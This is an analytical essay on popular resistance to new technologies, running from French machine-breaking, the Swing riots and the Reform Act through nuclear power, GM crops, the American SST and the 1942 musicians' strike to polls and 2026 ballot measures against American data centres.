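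Horn contrasts Sauvade with James Hargreaves, the inventor of the spinning jenny. After crowds in Lancashire destroyed his machines in the 1760s, Hargreaves moved to Nottinghamshire, evidently thinking he could do business there even though the county had its own long record of frame-breaking. In France, even an owner who had never been attacked might decide not to invest after seeing what happened in Troyes, so counting broken machines could greatly understate the damage.

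### Did fear of revolt hold France back?

Horn has good evidence for particular towns. Manufacturers in Troyes said they had stopped investing because rioters often attacked machines, though this could be a little self-serving, since they were asking the National Assembly for money at the time. Officials in Amiens considered limiting the number of machines in 1792, and a commission in the Norman town of Yvetot recommended moving from cotton to linen because linen needed no new machinery. But Charles Ballot, an earlier historian of French industry, concluded that workers' hostility had not been a serious obstacle.

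The biggest difficulty for Horn's argument is that France was already far behind Britain in 1789. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen puts the number of jennies around 1790 at about 20,000 in Britain and 900 in France. Adding back all 700 jennies destroyed near Rouen would bring the French total to only 8% of the British one. Britain also had about 150 large water-powered spinning mills, while France had four.

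Allen attributes this gap to the price of labour. A jenny saved wages, so it paid off best where wages were high. He estimates that it returned about 38% a year in Britain and 2.5% in France. If he is right, most French manufacturers had little reason to buy one even without the danger of a riot. Other historians dispute his wage figures, particularly for the women who did most of the spinning.

British competition was another obstacle to French mechanisation. A 1786 trade treaty had opened the French market to cheaper British textiles. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018), Réka Juhász used Napoleon's blockade of British trade as a natural experiment to test the effect of this competition. The blockade diverted smuggled British goods to southern routes, so it protected northern France better than the south. The better-protected areas expanded mechanised cotton spinning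 more. Napoleon's police kept order in both regions, so better policing can't easily explain the difference. The north also included Normandy, where crowds had broken the most machines, so the memory of 1789 did not keep spinning machinery out permanently.

The 1790s also brought war, inflation and a shortage of raw cotton, any of which could have stopped a cautious manufacturer from investing. Fear of revolt probably prolonged France's delay, and in Troyes and Saint-Étienne it may have been the main cause. But that fear doesn't explain why Britain was so far ahead to begin with.

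### The Swing riots

Threshing machines caused the largest English revolt. Farm labourers had earned up to half of their winter income by threshing grain by hand to separate it from its husks. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. Horses, women and boys could operate the machines, so the men who lost the work did not get better jobs in return.

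In August 1830, after bad weather and a poor harvest, labourers in Kent began to burn haystacks and break threshing machines. The revolt spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking, looting and attacks on authorities by 1832. Farmers received threatening letters from "Captain Swing", an invented leader whose name probably came from the swinging stick of the flail used to thresh by hand.

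In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) examined how much the machines had contributed to the revolt. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from before the revolt for the words "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements, mostly for farms that came with a machine or from manufacturers listing their customers. They added machines mentioned in government-sponsored farming surveys and mapped them across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% of parishes with at least one.

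Farmers might have avoided buying machines where labourers were already angry, which would make the machines' effect on unrest look smaller than it was. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrumental variable. Wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably, and British farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none. Heavy soil had no detectable link with poor relief, population density or earlier unrest. It began to predict riots only in 1830, after the machines had spread.

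The estimate divides the effect of soil on riots by its effect on machines. Going from no heavy soil to all heavy soil reduced the number of riots in a parish by 0.214 and the number of recorded machines by 0.033, after adjusting for other differences:

0.214 ÷ 0.033 = about 6.5 riots for each machine.

A simple comparison without the instrument gives about 0.4 additional riots per recorded machine. This estimate is probably lower largely because many machines are missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them, or 11%. If the same share of machines went unrecorded everywhere, each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, and one real machine would have led to roughly 0.7 additional riots.

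Even so, the estimate is probably too high. At 6.5 riots per machine, the average parish's 0.062 recorded machines would account for 0.4 riots, more than the 0.31 it had from all causes. The margin of error does include more believable values. Wheat parishes may also have depended more on winter threshing, which would have made their labourers more vulnerable to a bad year. There is strong evidence that machines caused riots, but much weaker evidence of how many they caused.

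Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. The link between machines and riots was a third as strong in the closer half as in the farther half, perhaps because labourers who lost their winter work could find jobs in a town. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which poor families had once kept a cow or a few sheep. These results rest on simple comparisons, and Caprettini and Voth treat them as suggestive.

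### What happened to the threshing machines

The army put down the revolt. Courts sentenced 252 people to death, but the government hanged only 19. It sent nearly 500 people to Australia. Still, the labourers were far more successful against machines than the Luddites had been. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return to southern England on the same scale for at least a generation. Many farms also raised wages for a short time.

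The labourers had some help from their employers. Farmers paid a local tax that supported the unemployed, so a threshing machine that cut a farmer's wage bill in winter also tended to raise his taxes. Some farmers gave up their machines with little resistance. In Norfolk, local magistrates publicly advised farmers to stop using them and pay higher wages. Lord Melbourne, the minister responsible for public order, rebuked magistrates for such advice and told them that threshing machines deserved the same protection as any other property.

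Melbourne behaved as Frey and Mokyr would expect, but the Norfolk magistrates did not. They had to live among the labourers and, unlike a minister in London, did not have to worry about whether England could compete with France. A national government's support for a technology helps its owners less if local officials would rather keep the peace.

It is unclear how much fear contributed to the machines' disappearance. Southern England had more labourers than its farms needed in winter, so farmers could thresh cheaply by hand. Steam-powered threshing spread in the 1850s, after many labourers had left for towns and railway work. The newspaper data end in July 1830, so nobody can use them to check whether machines disappeared faster from the parishes that rioted.

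### From the riots to the Reform Act

The Swing riots also broke out between two general elections, held in the summer of 1830 and the spring of 1831. At most 3% of the English population could vote. Large industrial towns such as Manchester had no members of parliament (MPs) of their own, while rich patrons controlled the seats of many "rotten boroughs" with hardly any inhabitants. The Whigs, a mostly aristocratic party, wanted to give some seats to the industrial towns and the vote to more property owners. The Tories opposed this.

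A Whig government took office in November 1830 and introduced a reform bill. On 22 March 1831 the House of Commons approved its general principle by 302 votes to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, could not expect the House of Lords to pass a bill that had a Commons majority of one, so he called an election. The Whigs and their radical allies raised their share of English seats from 42.9% to 56.6%.

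Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, asked whether the riots had frightened voters into supporting reform. They mapped 2,818 Swing riots and counted those within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies, finding an average of 9.5 per constituency. Most constituencies were small market towns surrounded by farmland, so their voters could see the fires or meet the victims at market.

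Each additional riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share of seats, after adjusting for their earlier results and local conditions. Aidt and Franck say this explains about half of the reformers' gain, which slightly overstates the effect they calculated. They estimate that the riots raised the average share from 42.9% to 48.1%, or 5.2 of the 13.7 points gained (38%).

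Their other methods give larger effects. When they matched constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none, the riots explained about three quarters of the gain. They also used an instrumental variable, the time it took to walk by road from each constituency to Sevenoaks, the village in Kent where the first riots happened. The revolt had spread along the roads as labourers heard about riots nearby. Each extra day's walk from Sevenoaks reduced the number of riots near a constituency by 1.03 and the reformers' share by 2.6 points, so each riot raised their share by about 2.5 points. With an average of 9.5 riots near each constituency, that comes to 24 points, more than the whole gain. Taken literally, this means the reformers would have lost seats without the riots.

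This instrument is weak in one respect, because places near Sevenoaks are also near London and differ from Cornwall in many ways. Aidt and Franck adjust for links to London and for the type of farming. They also show that neither distance to Sevenoaks nor the number of riots predicts the 1830 election result, which came before the revolt had spread. Riots 50 to 75 km away had no detectable effect in 1831, which supports the idea that voters reacted to what they saw for themselves. But when Aidt and Franck add latitude and longitude, distance to Sevenoaks no longer predicts the riots well enough to give a reliable estimate of how much they affected the vote. The evidence for the direction of the effect is convincing, and the lowest estimate is the safest guide to its size.

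*What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck's study of how English MPs voted on the reform bill, found that petitions and peaceful campaigning influenced them more than violence did. Urban violence in an MP's county made him somewhat more likely to support reform, but rural violence had no effect. The House of Commons received 400 petitions about reform from English constituencies between September 1830 and the vote, compared with 20 in the previous two and a half years. Self-interest also mattered, as MPs from counties that would gain seats were more likely to vote yes. The bill passed by one vote, so any of these influences could have decided the result.

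Both findings can be true. Most MPs had a home in London and many rarely visited the place they represented, while voters in a market town lived a few miles from burning haystacks. The study also relied on county totals, a crude measure of what an MP knew about, so it could have missed an effect of rural riots.

### Fear of revolution or the cost of policing?

The Reform Act became law in June 1832, after the Lords had rejected one version and unrest had again broken out in the industrial towns. It raised the electorate to between 4% and 6% of the English population. The new voters were mostly middle-class property owners. The labourers who had rioted got nothing, much as the tsar's officials gave restive Russian peasants fewer seats. The electorate shrank in about a third of constituencies because the act took the vote away from some poor people.

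This fits badly with the simplest version of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which the elite gives the vote to the people who threaten it. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters and patrons may have hoped limited reform would separate radical leaders from the rural and urban poor. An uprising is more dangerous if shopkeepers and lawyers help lead it, so an elite could make itself safer by giving them the vote without extending it to labourers.

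Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2021), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, argue instead that the Whigs worried more about the king than about the mob. The Crown received money for civil government that parliament did not review every year, and ministers used it to reward loyal MPs. Country gentlemen rejected a professional police force, even after crowds rampaged through London for nearly a week in the Gordon riots of 1780, because they thought the Crown would control it. Landowners therefore had to keep order themselves by serving as unpaid magistrates, joining volunteer cavalry and paying private associations to prosecute thieves.

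The Swing riots made this arrangement expensive, and spending on the volunteer cavalry more than tripled in 1831. Cox and colleagues argue that landowners near the riots supported the Whigs because they wanted someone else to share the cost. Once parliament controlled the Crown's spending and taxpayers controlled parliament, a police force no longer looked like a threat to liberty. The government announced plans for police reform in December 1831, and an 1835 law required 178 towns to set up forces.

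They test this at three points. In November 1830 a vote on the Crown's finances brought down the Tory government, and MPs for counties with more riots were more likely to vote against it. They accept that nearby riots helped the Whigs in the 1831 election, but attribute this to policing costs rather than fear. After 1835, towns with a typical number of arrested rioters within 30 km spent 77% more per person on their new police than towns with none.

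The debates in parliament also support them. When the government introduced the reform bill, speakers mentioned the excessive influence of the Crown and rich patrons about ten times as often as revolution or disorder. But an MP who was worried about the mob had good reason not to say so.

The police spending is weaker evidence than it appears, because fear of revolution could still explain why towns near the old riots spent more several years after the Reform Act. Cox and colleagues argue that this fear should have disappeared once the act passed, but the act gave the rioters nothing, and townspeople had good reason to go on fearing them. The election also came seven months before the government announced its plans for the police, so voters would have had to guess what the Whigs intended. They may simply have approved of how firmly Melbourne had put down the riots.

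How investors treated British government bonds might show how seriously people took the danger, because a revolution could have made the bonds worthless. Cox and colleagues say investors did not sell as they would have if they had expected the regime to fall. Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt, in *How Did Britain Democratize?* (2015), found that the interest rate on the bonds rose before the reform and fell after it passed, which suggests that investors were at least uneasy.

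The riots could have helped reform pass under both explanations, which differ on whether the elite shared power to make the country safer from revolution or mainly to spread the burden of keeping order. In the second case, it shared power with the middle class to control the poor more effectively, and concession and repression were parts of the same policy. The treatment of the labourers fits this second explanation better. In 1834 the reformed parliament passed a new Poor Law that made it much harder for able-bodied people to get help outside a workhouse, and most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

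## Has public opposition stopped a modern technology?

After the Swing riots, southern English farms did without most threshing machines for a generation, although Parliament never banned the machines. Since 1945, opponents of a technology have usually been able to challenge a licence, go to court or vote against a government instead of breaking machines. This has helped to keep nuclear power out of several countries, most genetically modified crops out of European fields and American supersonic airliners out of production. High costs and bad forecasts also contributed, and other countries carried on with all three technologies.

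### Nuclear power in four democracies

In the early 1970s France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany were all planning to build many reactors, and each soon had an anti-nuclear movement. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt explained why these movements had such different results, using two features of each country's political system. The first was how easily new demands could reach decision-makers through parties, parliament and talks with interest groups. The second was how well the state could carry out its policies, which depended on how centralised it was, how much control it had over industry, and how far courts could interfere.

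| Country | Open to challengers | Able to carry out its plans | Average delay to reactors by 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | No | Yes | 16 months |
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | 26 months |
| West Germany | No | No | 56 months |
| United States | Yes | No | 86 months |

The openness of the political system mainly affected the protesters' tactics. Swedes and Americans tended to lobby, campaign in elections and argue at licensing hearings, while the French and West Germans more often occupied building sites and fought the police. The length of the delays depended more on the state's ability to carry out its plans.

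Delay was expensive because a utility pays interest on a reactor long before it can sell any electricity from it. Suppose a utility has borrowed $1 billion at 10% when work stops. A delay of 16 months, the French average, raises the debt to about $1.14 billion, and the American average of 86 months raises it to almost $2 billion. Real utilities borrow gradually, so the actual effect is smaller, but opponents could still do a lot of damage without winning in court. Kitschelt found no case in which an appeals court in the United States or West Germany permanently revoked a nuclear licence.

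Sweden's anti-nuclear movement won a promise to close the country's reactors, but later parliaments were free to drop it. After a referendum in 1980, parliament agreed to limit the country to 12 reactors and to close them all by 2010. Sweden finished the 12 reactors, and six of them are still running.

### Protest, cost and weak demand

Kitschelt's scheme puts one country in each of its four categories, so almost any other difference between the countries could explain the results. Felix Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, tested similar ideas on 18 rich democracies. For each country, he calculated the share of reactors planned before the 1986 Chernobyl accident that were cancelled or closed early for reasons other than technical or economic failure.

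The movement's size had no clear effect. France's movement was one of the strongest and failed, while moderate ones in Denmark and Norway won completely. Divisions among politicians were most closely linked to success. Openness made no clear difference across all 18 countries, but it did once Kolb left out Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where the movement appeared before the country had built any reactors. A government that has not yet spent much on a technology can abandon it fairly cheaply. Kolb could not cleanly separate these influences because there were so few countries, and small size, hostile voters and divided parties often went together.

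Kitschelt and Kolb also disagree about what openness is. Kitschelt called West Germany closed, and counted its strong courts and regional governments as obstacles to the state. Kolb ranked it among the most open countries because he saw those institutions as ways for protesters to influence policy. They agree about what happened there, and the label matters less than the fact that somebody outside the national government could stop the work.

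Political divisions helped opponents of nuclear power in the German courts. The courts rejected every suit against nuclear power while the parties supported it, but became less predictable after 1975, when that support began to break down. In 1977 they suspended construction at four sites. At one of them, Brokdorf, the government had claimed that the public interest required building to continue, and the court asked how it could know the public interest when politicians contradicted one another. French courts had much less room to act because France had no atomic energy law, only regulations and decrees. Between 1975 and 1981 opponents sued to stop more than 14 planned French plants and lost or had their cases dismissed nearly every time.

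Protesters occupied the site of a planned nuclear reactor at Wyhl, in south-western Germany, for most of 1975, until the state government and the builder agreed to a moratorium. The plant was never built. In July 1977 at least 40,000 people marched on Creys-Malville, in eastern France, where the government was building an experimental fast-breeder reactor. The march ended in violence, the movement lost much of its support, and the government did not change its policy.

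But many reactors would have run into trouble even without protesters. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, enough to double every decade. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth fell to about 3%, enough to raise electricity use by only a third in a decade. Orders for new American reactors dropped from about 40 in 1973 to four in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Kolb accepts that utilities cancelled plants for economic reasons, but argues that opponents helped create those reasons by raising costs. He adds that delay gave utilities time to discover that their forecasts were wrong before they had finished building. France, which built quickly, ended up with more capacity than it needed.

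Kolb cites a 1981 estimate that nuclear electricity in West Germany cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour and would have cost 6.1 without court-ordered delays and changes in safety rules. The lower figure is probably too favourable to the industry, because it counts every safety improvement as waste. Stricter rules in the 1970s roughly doubled the materials and labour needed per unit of capacity, but they presumably also made the plants that opened safer.

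Protesters can't be credited with every cancelled reactor, as Britain shows. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak compare the share of electricity that eight countries expected in 1974 to get from nuclear power with the share they got in 1988. Germany planned 47% and reached 34%. Britain planned 43% and reached 19%, although its anti-nuclear movement was very weak, because the industry had many problems of its own. France and Belgium exceeded their planned shares.

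### What accidents changed

Koopmans and Duyvendak treated Chernobyl as close to a natural experiment, because the radioactive cloud reached several countries at once and people could not see or feel it. Protest surged in West Germany. Switzerland had a few mass demonstrations, protest turnout in France hardly changed, and the Dutch barely reacted. German activists were already campaigning against a nuclear reprocessing plant in Bavaria and had drawn 80,000 people to a demonstration less than a month earlier. The German political parties were also divided.

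The Chernobyl accident happened shortly before a Dutch national election, and the government quickly postponed its decision on two new reactors. The anti-nuclear movement got this concession with almost no protest, so a researcher who counted only demonstrations would wrongly conclude that Chernobyl had no effect in the Netherlands.

Public opinion on nuclear power seems partly to have followed the political outcome. In 1978 opponents slightly outnumbered supporters in France, while supporters were ahead in Denmark and Italy. By 1987 the Danes and Italians had turned heavily against nuclear power and the French had moved slightly in favour. Koopmans and Duyvendak suggest that people stop seeing something as a problem when they see no chance of changing it. The Chernobyl accident happened between the two surveys and must account for some of the shift, but it alone doesn't explain why French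 opinion moved the other way.

In the United States, technology companies are backing new nuclear reactors to power their data centres. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that local opposition could obstruct these reactors, because the host communities would bear the risks and get few direct economic benefits.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

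In April 1998 the European Union (EU) approved an insect-resistant maize for planting. It approved a few more genetically modified (GM) products that year and then nothing until May 2004. The EU never voted for a ban, but new products needed the support of a large majority of member governments. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which together had enough votes to block approvals, announced that they would do so until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing.

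Europeans had not always objected to GM food. British supermarkets began selling a clearly labelled GM tomato purée in 1996, and it sold well. But in March of that year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of insisting that beef was safe. That autumn, American GM soya arrived in Europe already mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not avoid it. Rachel Schurman and William Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), argue that activists benefited because a few grocery chains sold most of the food and competed for the same customers. Once one chain promised to remove GM ingredients from its own products, the others had a strong reason to follow, and none of them gave up much, because ordinary soya and maize were easy to buy.

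The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 about the EU's delays in approving GM products. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had broken trade rules by delaying approvals without good reason. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU could require approval. By then the EU had introduced new labelling rules and started approving imports again, but the ruling did not get European farmers to plant GM seed. A 2015 EU law lets each member country ban the growing of GM crops on its territory, and 17 countries soon asked to do so for their entire territory.

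Farmers outside the EU kept planting genetically modified (GM) crops. The worldwide area grew from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004 and 190 million in 2019, according to the annual reports of ISAAA, an organisation that promotes the technology. In 2019 the United States, Brazil, Argentina and Canada had about 84% of the total, while the EU had less than 0.1%, nearly all of it in Spain.

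The European opposition had some effect abroad. In 2004 Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, shelved a GM wheat because North American farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. But Europe still buys about 30 million tonnes of soya a year, most of it GM, to feed its animals, and the meat and milk from those animals need no GM label. The opponents got a near-ban on planting and a label on GM food that people eat directly, but they did not stop Europeans from relying on the technology.

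### The American supersonic airliner

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a shock wave that people all along its route hear as a bang. The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel point out in *Advice and Dissent* that the American government knew this before President Kennedy proposed a supersonic transport, or SST, in 1963. In 1964 the government tested public tolerance of the noise by sending military jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months. About a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with the booms.

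In *The Great Boomdoggle*, David Suisman divides the campaign against the aircraft into three phases. Until 1966 it depended mainly on one Swedish aviation expert, Bo Lundberg. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, then led a citizens' league against the sonic boom. From 1970 a coalition that included national environmental groups took the campaign to Congress. Suisman considers the boom the key to the campaign's success.

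The boom alone can't explain the timing, since Congress had known about it for years and kept funding the project. Cost had become a bigger problem by 1970. Boeing won the contract with a design whose wings swung back in flight, which proved too heavy and complicated to build, according to HistoryLink, an encyclopedia of Washington State history. Airlines had ordered 122 aircraft, but the government was financing most of the development. By March 1971 the project had cost $860 million, and a newspaper editorial that month, *Supersonic flight*, remarked that economists and ecologists were for once on the same side. The noise also weakened the economic case, because if people would not tolerate the boom, airlines could fly the SST at full speed only over the sea, and fewer of them would buy it.

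The House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 against further money for the SST, and the Senate followed on 24 March by 51 to 46, despite pressure from the administration, unions and industry (*Senate Defeats SST*, Harvard Crimson). Either chamber would have kept the project going if six House members or three senators, respectively, had switched sides. The administration tried to revive it in May, but the Senate refused by a wider margin, 58 to 37 (*S.S.T. Vote*, the *Press*, New Zealand, 1971).

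After Congress cut off its subsidy, Boeing was still free to build the SST with its own money but did not try. Britain and France built the Concorde, but only their own national airlines ever bought it for regular service, so the SST's opponents may have stopped an aircraft that would have failed anyway. The opponents also won a 1973 US ban on civil supersonic flight over land, which stood for more than fifty years before President Trump ordered regulators in June 2025 to repeal it.

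### Technologies that nobody pursued

The research group AI Impacts has tried to collect such cases more systematically in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for situations in which somebody could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to other people. Its researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and then chose promising ones to study. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint happens, but it can't show how often, because the researchers were looking for cases where it had happened.

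AI Impacts has investigated three technologies so far, including nuclear power, according to its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. It estimates that countries that rejected nuclear power lose $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, although it acknowledges in *Nuclear power* that the financial costs are highly disputed. It lists GM crops only as a plausible case that it has not examined. Matthijs Maas has compiled a separate list of about 160 candidates, many of which also need further study.

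Another example is geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit at about a thousand times as much. Governments say they don't know enough about the risks, and one reason they don't is that most climate scientists have opposed the research and small campaign groups have stopped particular experiments. This opposition held back research without a mass movement. A prominent scientist broke the taboo on this research in 2006, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold.

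The third case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have delivered the COVID-19 vaccines more than a month sooner, but ethical rules and the committees that enforce them made companies wait.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives the main reason to doubt these cases, which is that no single company or government could have collected most of the benefit. Nobody can charge everyone who benefits from a cooler climate, and a utility that replaces coal with nuclear power isn't paid for the lung disease it prevents. The incentive to pursue these technologies may therefore have been much weaker than their total benefits suggest. AI Impacts expects developers to find it easier to profit from AI.

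### A strike against recorded music

Calestous Juma's *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) describes resistance to innovations from coffee to genetically modified salmon. He argues that people are most hostile when they expect a small group to get the benefits while everyone else shares the risks. The opponents lost in several of his cases, including that of the American musicians who tried to stop records from replacing them.

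By 1942 radio stations and bars were playing records instead of hiring bands, and sound films had already put thousands of cinema musicians out of work. The musicians' union had a stronger position than the Luddites because recording still required its members. On 1 August its president, James Petrillo, forbade them to make any more records.

The companies sold old recordings and ones they had stockpiled before the strike. They also recorded singers backed by choirs, because singers did not belong to the union. But these stopgaps could not last, and Decca settled in 1943. Columbia and RCA Victor settled in November 1944, after Petrillo had refused an appeal from President Roosevelt. The companies agreed to pay a small royalty on each record into a union fund, which hired musicians for free public concerts.

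Congress then made it illegal for employers to pay into a fund that a union controlled alone. A second strike in 1948 saved the payments by putting them under an independent trustee. The musicians had won a share of the money, but stations and bars went on replacing them with records. No official could refuse to license a jukebox to protect musicians' jobs, and a radio station that went back to live bands would have paid more than its competitors for much the same programme.

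### Conditions that recur

| | Nuclear power in the West | GM crops in Europe | American SST | Recorded music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few large, visible sites | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Officials can refuse a licence or money | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Substitute available | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only at higher cost |
| Harm concentrated in particular places | Yes | No | Along flight paths | No |
| Little loss to rivals abroad | At first | Mostly | Yes, in hindsight | Not an issue |

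The clearest difference between the successes and the musicians' failure is that **officials could refuse a licence or subsidy**. AI Impacts suggests that officials often use this power because the public blames a regulator who approves something that goes wrong, but rarely notices one who turns down something useful. The power helps opponents only if the officials who hold it are willing to refuse. France also required licences, but the government that controlled them wanted the reactors.

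Large sites give protesters a place to gather, and because they take years to build, even a temporary court order costs the owner money. Opponents of GM crops managed without such sites by putting pressure on a few supermarket chains, since farmers won't plant a crop they can't sell.

**Substitutes** make it easier for people to live without a technology they have rejected. American travellers still had ordinary jets, and most of the countries that gave up reactors could burn coal. But the importance of substitutes is easy to exaggerate. Kolb found no link across his 18 countries between dependence on imported energy and the fate of the nuclear programme. France's choice of nuclear power is often attributed to its shortage of domestic fuel, but Denmark relied even more on imported energy and rejected nuclear power.

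**Concentrated local harm** gives residents a strong reason to organise, while the benefits go to customers far away. In case studies cited by Kitschelt, protest at nuclear sites depended on whether the area already had polluting industry, how much money the community received, and how secretively officials made the decision. A developer can change the last two. People who now oppose data centres near their homes have complaints similar to those of residents near planned reactors in 1975.

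The main argument for the American supersonic transport (SST) was foreign competition, since the Concorde and a Soviet supersonic airliner were already on the way. That argument failed only because neither aircraft made money. With nuclear power, the loss to foreign competitors appeared later. A country can't easily lose its electricity customers to a foreign reactor, but it can lose the industry that builds reactors. *The Nuclear Energy Race*, an article in a Yale journal, counts about 70 reactors under construction worldwide and says that the nuclear revival is happening without the West.

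AI Impacts gives two reasons why these precedents might not carry over to AI. First, everyone can tell when a company starts to build a reactor, whereas a data centre training a dangerous AI system may look just like one updating a search engine. Second, the harm from earlier technologies grew roughly with how much people built, so stopping half of the reactors removed about half of the danger. If a single AI system could threaten the whole world, stopping most of the projects would still not make opponents safe. Danish campaigners faced a milder version of this problem, because they kept reactors out of Denmark but Sweden ran one at Barsebäck, about 20 km across the water from Copenhagen, until 2005.

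## How strong is the backlash against AI, and what has it blocked?

Data centres, like nuclear reactors, are easy to see and need official permission, so opponents have a chance of stopping them. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose tighter limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). On the same day, Texans voted out Governor Greg Abbott, who had courted the industry for years. Yet Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to invest more than $700 billion in American data centres in 2026, according to Levy's *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (2026).

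### What people dislike, and how much they care

People who dislike AI may not mind data centres, and people who oppose a nearby data centre may still vote on other issues. Commentators often cite a poll about one of these attitudes as evidence of another.

Most US voters think AI does more harm than good, according to CBS News' exit polls, reported in its *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Those voters opposed having a data centre in their community, while people who expected AI to help society were more open to one.

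Most people who oppose data centres give reasons other than distrust of AI. In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, published by The Conversation (2026), 65% opposed building data centres in their communities. Asked to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Developers might satisfy some of the first three groups by offering quieter fans or paying for their own power lines, but this would do nothing for people who distrust AI. Data centres also do a great deal of ordinary cloud computing, so people who vote against one aren't always opposing AI.

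Other polls found similar or greater opposition to a nearby data centre. About seven in ten people were opposed in a May Gallup poll cited by Truthout (2026), as were 75% in an August Heatmap poll, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). In NBC's exit poll, 76% were opposed. These figures don't show that opposition grew during the year, because some pollsters asked all adults and others asked only people who voted. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to be opposed in the Heatmap poll, but 52% of them were.

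Far fewer people treat the issue as a priority. In May, 1% of likely voters in contested congressional districts chose AI as the top priority for Congress, according to Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026). Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, found that only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues. In an October NBC poll, 3% called AI data centres the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

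The exit polls seem to contradict this. In NBC's, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). A separate Associated Press (AP) voter poll had a similar result (KSL, *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*).

| Poll | What people had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
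| Navigator Research, May | Top priority for Congress | 1% chose AI |
| NBC, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres |
| AP, November | How much data centres mattered to their vote | About 25% said "crucial" |
| NBC exit poll, November | How much data centres mattered to their vote | 23% said "crucial", 33% "major" |

In the first two polls, people had to choose a single issue, while in the others they rated each issue separately. A voter who blames data centres for her electricity bill can name the cost of living as her top issue and still call data centres crucial. Many issues got high ratings when rated separately. Hot Air's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026) cites an exit-poll figure of 74% for voters who called the war with Iran a crucial or major factor. That figure and NBC's 56% for data centres add up to 130%, so if both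 describe the same voters, at least 30% of them rated both issues as crucial or major factors.

News outlets also differ on whether NBC asked about data centres alone or about both AI and data centres. If it asked about both, some of the 56% may have been worried about losing their jobs to AI rather than about data centres.

### Forty of 41 ballot measures

The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected extra reviews of certain industrial projects, including data centres.

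Other trackers give different totals, but all found that the industry lost nearly everywhere. The consulting firm Redbud counted 47 referendums in 12 states and found that restrictions had passed in 44 of the 45 with complete results. Ballotpedia's tally for the whole of 2026, quoted in Chen's *Election results 2026*, had 46 of 47 decided measures favouring limits. The totals depend heavily on what counts as one measure. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists votes in 18 Ohio communities. Wilmington voted separately on four pieces of land, and counting each vote gives the usual total of 21. Adding the recall votes against four local officials would make it 25.

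Eleven Ohio municipalities banned data centres within their limits, and most of the bans apply only to large ones. There was no statewide ban, although The Conversation refers to an "outright ban on data center construction in Ohio".

| What the ban covers | Municipalities | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres | Granville, Hubbard, Upper Sandusky | 76–82% |
| Those above 7.5 megawatts | Urbana | 77% |
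| Those above 25 megawatts | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon, Pataskala, Piqua, Sunbury, Trenton | 61–80% |

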